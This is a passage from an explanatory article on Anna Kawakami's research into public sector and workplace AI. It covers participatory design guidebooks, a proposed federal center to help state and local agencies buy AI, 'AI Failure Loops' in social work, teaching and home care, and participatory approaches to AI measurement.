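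More participation may not produce better tools, either. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, proposed a workshop partly because there was little evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. CHI 2026 included a workshop titled "Participation, Procurement & Proof of Impact in Public Sector AI Innovation." Its organizers planned to have participants draft requirements for vendor contracts and suggest ways to measure the public's influence, such as a log that links public comments to changes in a project. Such a log would help expose empty consultation, but it could also repeat the problem Pandey and Saxena describe, because someone who opposes the whole project has no particular change to request.

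Even a good toolkit can go unused if it is inconvenient. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a website to help designers think about values and harms early in an AI project. The 30 designers in the survey valued the content but found it awkward to leave their usual software to use it, so the team rebuilt it inside a shared whiteboard program. Public agencies have their own routines. The City and County of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook*, for example, has steps for choosing a problem, deciding whether AI can help, and running and evaluating a pilot. The guidebook would have to fit into a process like that, which is why it groups its questions into separate modules.

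Kawakami and her co-authors expected few agencies to adopt the guidebook. They suggested that outside pressure may be necessary, since US agencies do not have to document their early discussions about AI. They also planned to match the guidebook's questions to the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that some agencies already follow. But the city leader in *Studying Up* complained that federal guidelines often assume staff that cities do not have. The guidebook has a similar problem, because someone has to run the workshops, make sure follow-up tasks get done and answer the public.

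It also has a gap on buying. None of the 132 questions mentions a vendor or a contract, although one of the situations participants could choose was adopting an existing tool. An agency could go through the whole list and still sign a contract that lets the vendor keep its scoring method secret. Other researchers have since studied what vendors disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which analyzes how useful vendors' own reports are for vetting public sector AI, cites both of Kawakami's 2024 papers.

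### A federal center for states and cities

Kawakami and her advisors, Holstein and Zhu, addressed buying and the shortage of staff in a February 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*. They proposed that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, expand its AI Center of Excellence. The center supported federal agencies, and they wanted it to support state, local, tribal and territorial governments too. The idea grew out of *Studying Up*, which had suggested a federal technology unit to work with local agencies.

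The center would use a "hub and spoke" model. A small group of fellows from government, universities and civil society would form the hub, and existing agency employees would be the spokes. Each fellow would advise a group of agencies on their current projects. A fellow might help an agency new to AI work out what it needs, compare bids, draft a contract and plan maintenance, or help a more experienced agency with a tool that behaves unexpectedly. Agencies would also share contracts and lessons online. The authors argue that this would be cheaper than hiring experts at every agency, and that without it, the gap between well-funded agencies and others would grow.

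Agencies would not need the center's approval for anything. That makes the proposal easier for states to accept, but it limits what the center could do about vendors. A fellow could tell a city to demand an explanation of its road scores, and the vendor could still refuse to sign. The city leader in *Studying Up* wanted stronger measures, including federal requirements for companies. Others at the agency suggested making vendors liable in lawsuits over their tools and creating a system for agencies to rate them.

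In April 2025 the White House budget office issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers what federal agencies buy for themselves. The closest counterpart to the proposed center is the GovAI Coalition, a network that local governments set up on their own. The City of San José founded it in November 2023, more than a year before Kawakami's memo. By August 2025 it had over 850 member agencies, according to a presentation by the GovAI Coalition (2025), and members had contributed more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which let one agency buy on terms that another has negotiated. In 2026 the coalition published its *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives advice on involving residents.

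The coalition already does much of the sharing that the memo called for, though through peers rather than federal advisors. It may also be better placed to deal with vendors. In the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025), a speaker from the coalition describes agencies using their combined power to demand more accountability from AI companies. A vendor has more to lose by refusing terms that hundreds of agencies ask for than by walking away from one city's contract.

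## Why does she think AI keeps failing in social work, teaching and home care?

Kawakami argues that the people in charge of AI projects in these fields expect too much of the software and too little of the workers. She developed this argument with Jordan Taylor, Sarah Fox, Zhu and Holstein in the paper on AI Failure Loops, which *Big Data & Society* published in 2026. They argue that the two mistakes reinforce each other. Developers who think a job is simple build a tool that handles only the simple parts. When workers struggle with it, managers blame the workers, and the next developers see even less reason to consult them.

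The paper is about feminized labor, or jobs long regarded as women's work. Women hold about 85% of US jobs in home care and social work, and 77% of those in school teaching. These jobs pay less than others even after researchers account for education. One explanation is that employers treat care as love that needs little reward. Forecasters have often rated these jobs among the safest from automation, but Kawakami thinks the question of which jobs will disappear is a distraction. She wrote on the journal's blog in May 2026 that in many workplaces "the more immediate issue is not displacement but failure."

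Part of the argument goes back to 1993, when the anthropologist Diana Forsythe wrote that developers of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, left social and maintenance tasks out of their idea of work. As a result, the programs did not match what the specialists actually did. Kawakami and her co-authors add that workers' status affects how easily developers and managers can ignore them.

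### The six failure modes

Kawakami and her co-authors divide the cycle into six failure modes, each of which makes the others more likely.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise misunderstanding | People who commission or build a tool misjudge what workers know and do | Health care decision-makers regard home health aides as companions or babysitters |
| Managerial over worker needs | The tool serves the organization's targets at the workers' expense | Most home care technology helps agencies and higher-status staff |
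| Design exclusion | Workers have no part in the design, or count for less than others who do | The AFST's creators asked call screeners for their views only after building the model |
| Inappropriate evaluation | Tests favor the AI and put workers at a disadvantage | Managers judged screeners by how well they predicted removal from home, which was not what they were trying to do |
| Forced use | Workers cannot refuse the tool | Screeners felt they could disagree with the AFST only so often |
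| Unwarranted blame | Workers take the blame for the tool's faults | Commentators attribute poor use of classroom software to teachers' incompetence |

### How the cycle works in schools and home care

Tutoring software illustrates most of the cycle. Its developers have long wanted every pupil to work at their own pace with personal help. They sell it to schools and districts, and teachers often have little say in the purchase. A company can therefore succeed without learning much about how teachers run a class.

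Teachers need to keep a class roughly together so that pupils can discuss the same material, but self-paced software spreads them out. Kawakami and her co-authors cite studies of math classes, some by Holstein, in which teachers struggled with contradictions like this and eventually abandoned the software.

Evaluators rarely notice the extra work, because they mostly measure what pupils learn. When a product disappoints, people often blame teachers for being too old, uninterested or unskilled to use it, which the education researcher Neil Selwyn calls "teacher bashing." Districts and developers who accept this explanation do not look for faults in the design and have another reason to leave teachers out next time.

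Early developers of medical decision tools did not consult doctors either, and hospitals and researchers spent millions of dollars on software that doctors ignored. Because doctors were free to ignore it, developers had to find out why, and they gradually began to involve them. Kawakami and her co-authors conclude that a worker's status affects whether a failure leads to a better design.

The comparison also limits their theory. AI failed doctors too, so tools can fail even when their users are well regarded. Low status may better explain why the failures persist than why they happen. Even that is uncertain, because governments and investors have put billions of dollars into health care AI, and developers may listen to doctors partly because of that money.

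Few people design technology for home care workers. Home health aides help elderly and disabled people with washing, cooking and cleaning, and watch for changes in their health. A 2022 survey of the research found only nine studies of technology to support aides, and in seven of them aides were one of several groups of possible users. None of the studies measured the long-term effects on aides.

Much more research has gone into automating parts of the job, especially with care robots. A review of 27 papers found the robots had mixed results and seldom saved time, because caregivers had to operate and maintain them. Aides have also said that the software that matches them with clients doesn't account for personality or compassion, and that it could take away what little contact they have with their agencies.

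### How strong is the evidence?

Kawakami and her co-authors chose three US occupations in which they had more than ten years of combined experience, including fieldwork at five public agencies and in hundreds of schools and classrooms. They compared the three cases, noticed common patterns, and explored them in a focused review of academic research and other reports. They know the work at first hand, but they also rely heavily on their own earlier studies, especially for the AFST.

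A focused review is less strict than a systematic one, in which researchers set the rules for including studies in advance and try to find every study that qualifies. The authors refined their concept as they read. They can show that each kind of failure has happened and offer a plausible account of how the failures are connected, but they cannot say how common the cycle is or separate the effect of low status from the effects of tight budgets or poor engineering.

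The evidence is weakest for the last step in the loop, in which a bad tool lowers the standing of workers' expertise. To test this, researchers would need to compare workers' pay, influence or reputation before and after employers introduced a tool. The case studies rely instead on what workers and commentators have said.

AI has also had some successes in these three fields, so "AI keeps failing" is too broad a description. In child welfare, the *Better Together?* researchers and the AFST's designers both found smaller racial gaps with risk scores. Lumilo, Holstein's smart-glasses app for teachers, improved pupils' learning, according to a 2018 paper of his that Kawakami and her co-authors cite. These results do not refute the theory, because a tool can help families or pupils and still make the job worse.

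Another problem is that tools like Lumilo, which Holstein designed for teachers and with their help, have mostly remained research prototypes. Kawakami and her co-authors suggest that institutions have less incentive to buy technology that puts low-status workers' needs first.

### Would more capable AI break the loop?

Kawakami and her co-authors expect both hype and "actual increases in AI capabilities" to make the problem worse, as developers take on more tasks that depend on care and judgment. They base this prediction mostly on older systems. The latest known version of the AFST dates from 2019, the main tutoring studies from 2017 and 2021, and the review of care robots from 2022. None of these cases is good evidence of how well a current language model would do the work.

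Some of the failures came from technical limits that newer models may not have. The AFST, for instance, cannot use the caller's account of what happened. Screeners said they would rather have help making sense of the evidence in a case, which a language model is better suited to than a risk score. Software that matches aides with clients could also account for personality if it could use what both had said about themselves.

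More capable AI would help less when the goal is badly chosen. Even with a perfect prediction of which children will enter foster care, a screener still wouldn't know which child is in danger today. A better AI tutor might even make a teacher's problem worse, because the fastest pupils would get further ahead of the rest. Inappropriate evaluation would therefore remain, as would the part of expertise misunderstanding that concerns what the job is for.

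Whether workers are left out of the design, whether they are forced to use the tool, and whether managers' needs come first all depend on who buys the tool and who can refuse it. A stronger model would not change that, although workers might object less to a compulsory tool that was nearly always right. There would be fewer errors to blame on workers, but a social worker who wrongly overruled a very accurate tool would be in a worse position than one who wrongly overruled the AFST.

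Better models also pose a problem for the theory, which assumes that people have too much confidence in AI. Some of that confidence becomes justified as AI improves. If a model could do much of a social worker's job well, the cycle of failure would weaken. Displacement, which Kawakami considers less immediate in many workplaces, would then become the larger concern.

### Deciding what to measure

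Kawakami does not think the cycle is inevitable. She and her co-authors suggest that it could run in reverse, with tools that support workers' skills raising the standing of those skills, and better-respected workers having more influence over the next tool. One of their proposals is to let workers help decide what to measure when judging AI.

Accuracy figures don't measure many of the harms she writes about, including surveillance, lost autonomy, uncounted extra work, and blame for other people's mistakes. She also writes about harm to the public, such as racial bias in decisions about families. For a tutoring system, teachers might want to record how long they spend fixing problems, or whether the class can still hold a discussion. Kawakami and her co-authors also question whether organizations should compare workers with AI at all, since the comparison depends on a measure that the AI's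 developers usually choose.

The idea grew partly out of her internships at Microsoft, where she studied office workers. For *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (2023), Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues interviewed 33 people about technology that infers employees' wellbeing from data such as their emails or signals from a wearable device. A third were employees the technology might monitor, a third built AI, and a third worked in areas such as management, law or human resources and could influence whether a company used it.

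The researchers showed participants four storyboards, on work schedules, email interruptions, emotions, and productivity and job fit. Every story ended well for the employee, but the researchers left out details such as the accuracy of the sensing so that participants could question them. Some participants saw benefits, including one who thought that combined data from the whole company could reveal an organizational problem that human resources could fix. Others feared that managers would use the data in ways that harmed them. Participants also disagreed about what wellbeing meant, and the software's measures did not necessarily match any of their definitions. All were reacting to imagined products, and 29 worked for organizations with more than 10,000 employees.

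Asking employees for permission does not solve the problem. For *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues asked 15 people about an imaginary wellbeing app called Amellio. They used Planned Parenthood's standard that sexual consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Participants doubted that employees could freely refuse an employer who controlled their income and, in the US, often their health insurance. The researchers suggested a conversation with a manager about limits, but a union organizer thought this would expose anyone with doubts. Participants preferred to choose which functions they agreed to and to be able to change their minds later.

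Published information about AI has similar limits. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people in law and civil society about documents such as Google's Model Cards, which describe a model's performance and intended uses. They identified four barriers:

- The documents put the needs of technology companies before those of the people AI affects.
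- Companies can publish them for their most presentable models and keep quiet about the rest.
- Disclosure does not fix a harmful product, and can make it look acceptable.
- The documents can shift responsibility for safe use from the company to the user.

One participant objected to the emphasis on accuracy, saying "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." The participants may have been less critical than a more typical group, because the researchers worked for Microsoft at the time and some of the people they contacted refused on moral grounds to take part in research the company funded.

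In a one-hour tutorial at FAccT in 2025, *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice*, Kawakami and 11 colleagues argued for wider participation in AI measurement. They said evaluators often make poor assumptions when they turn an abstract idea, such as fairness, into something they can measure. They noted that other fields already involve the public in defining ideas like "peace" in a community or the "quality" of a service, and described similar efforts in AI as "nascent."

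Kawakami, Zhu and Holstein have developed the idea further in "AI Measurement as a Participatory Design Practice," which presents a multidisciplinary framework and a research agenda. The paper does not seem to have come out yet. According to Kawakami's CV, the three have also written two grant proposals for measures of "pro-worker AI" that workers would help design.

Funders can influence what counts as success before a project starts. In *Funding AI for Good*, a paper for CHI 2026, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) analyzed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements, worth about $410 million in total. Google suggested measures of "speed, accuracy, cost, or scalability" in an application guide, while the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, asked applicants to share the benefits with local communities. Most funders that wanted community involvement expected it late in a project, when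 people could comment but not change its scope. The researchers studied how funders described their programs, so they could not say how the funded projects turned out.

### Can participation work?

Kawakami and her co-authors also write that managers who arrange access to workers may influence what the workers say, and that the consultation may be only for show. In earlier design sessions, home health aides and teachers tended to talk about what their clients or pupils needed until the designers encouraged them to consider their own needs. Kawakami and her co-authors recommend paying workers for their time, working with unions, and letting workers control data about their work so that employers cannot use it to monitor them.

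The Living Library's *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* supports public involvement but lists common scientific concerns about whether the results are objective, reliable or valid beyond the group that took part. If each school district designed its own measures with its own teachers, products would be hard to compare. Interests can also conflict. If an AI tutor raises test scores but makes teachers' days harder, measuring both effects shows the conflict, but someone still has to decide which matters more.

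Workers who have helped to measure a tool's faults may still have to use it. Kawakami and her co-authors therefore want workers to have a say in organizations' AI policies, including when to stop using a tool. They also think critical research can help, and say it contributed to Denmark's cancellation of a child welfare risk tool and to some US states' decisions to drop similar ones. Their source for the US claim is a news report about Oregon, where the role of research is unproven.

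An MIT project could test part of the argument. Its researchers are working with the hospital system UMass Memorial Health and the SHARE AFSCME union to involve frontline staff in designing and introducing AI. Their hypothesis, according to MIT Sloan, is that this will improve work for all employees, especially women and people with family caregiving responsibilities.
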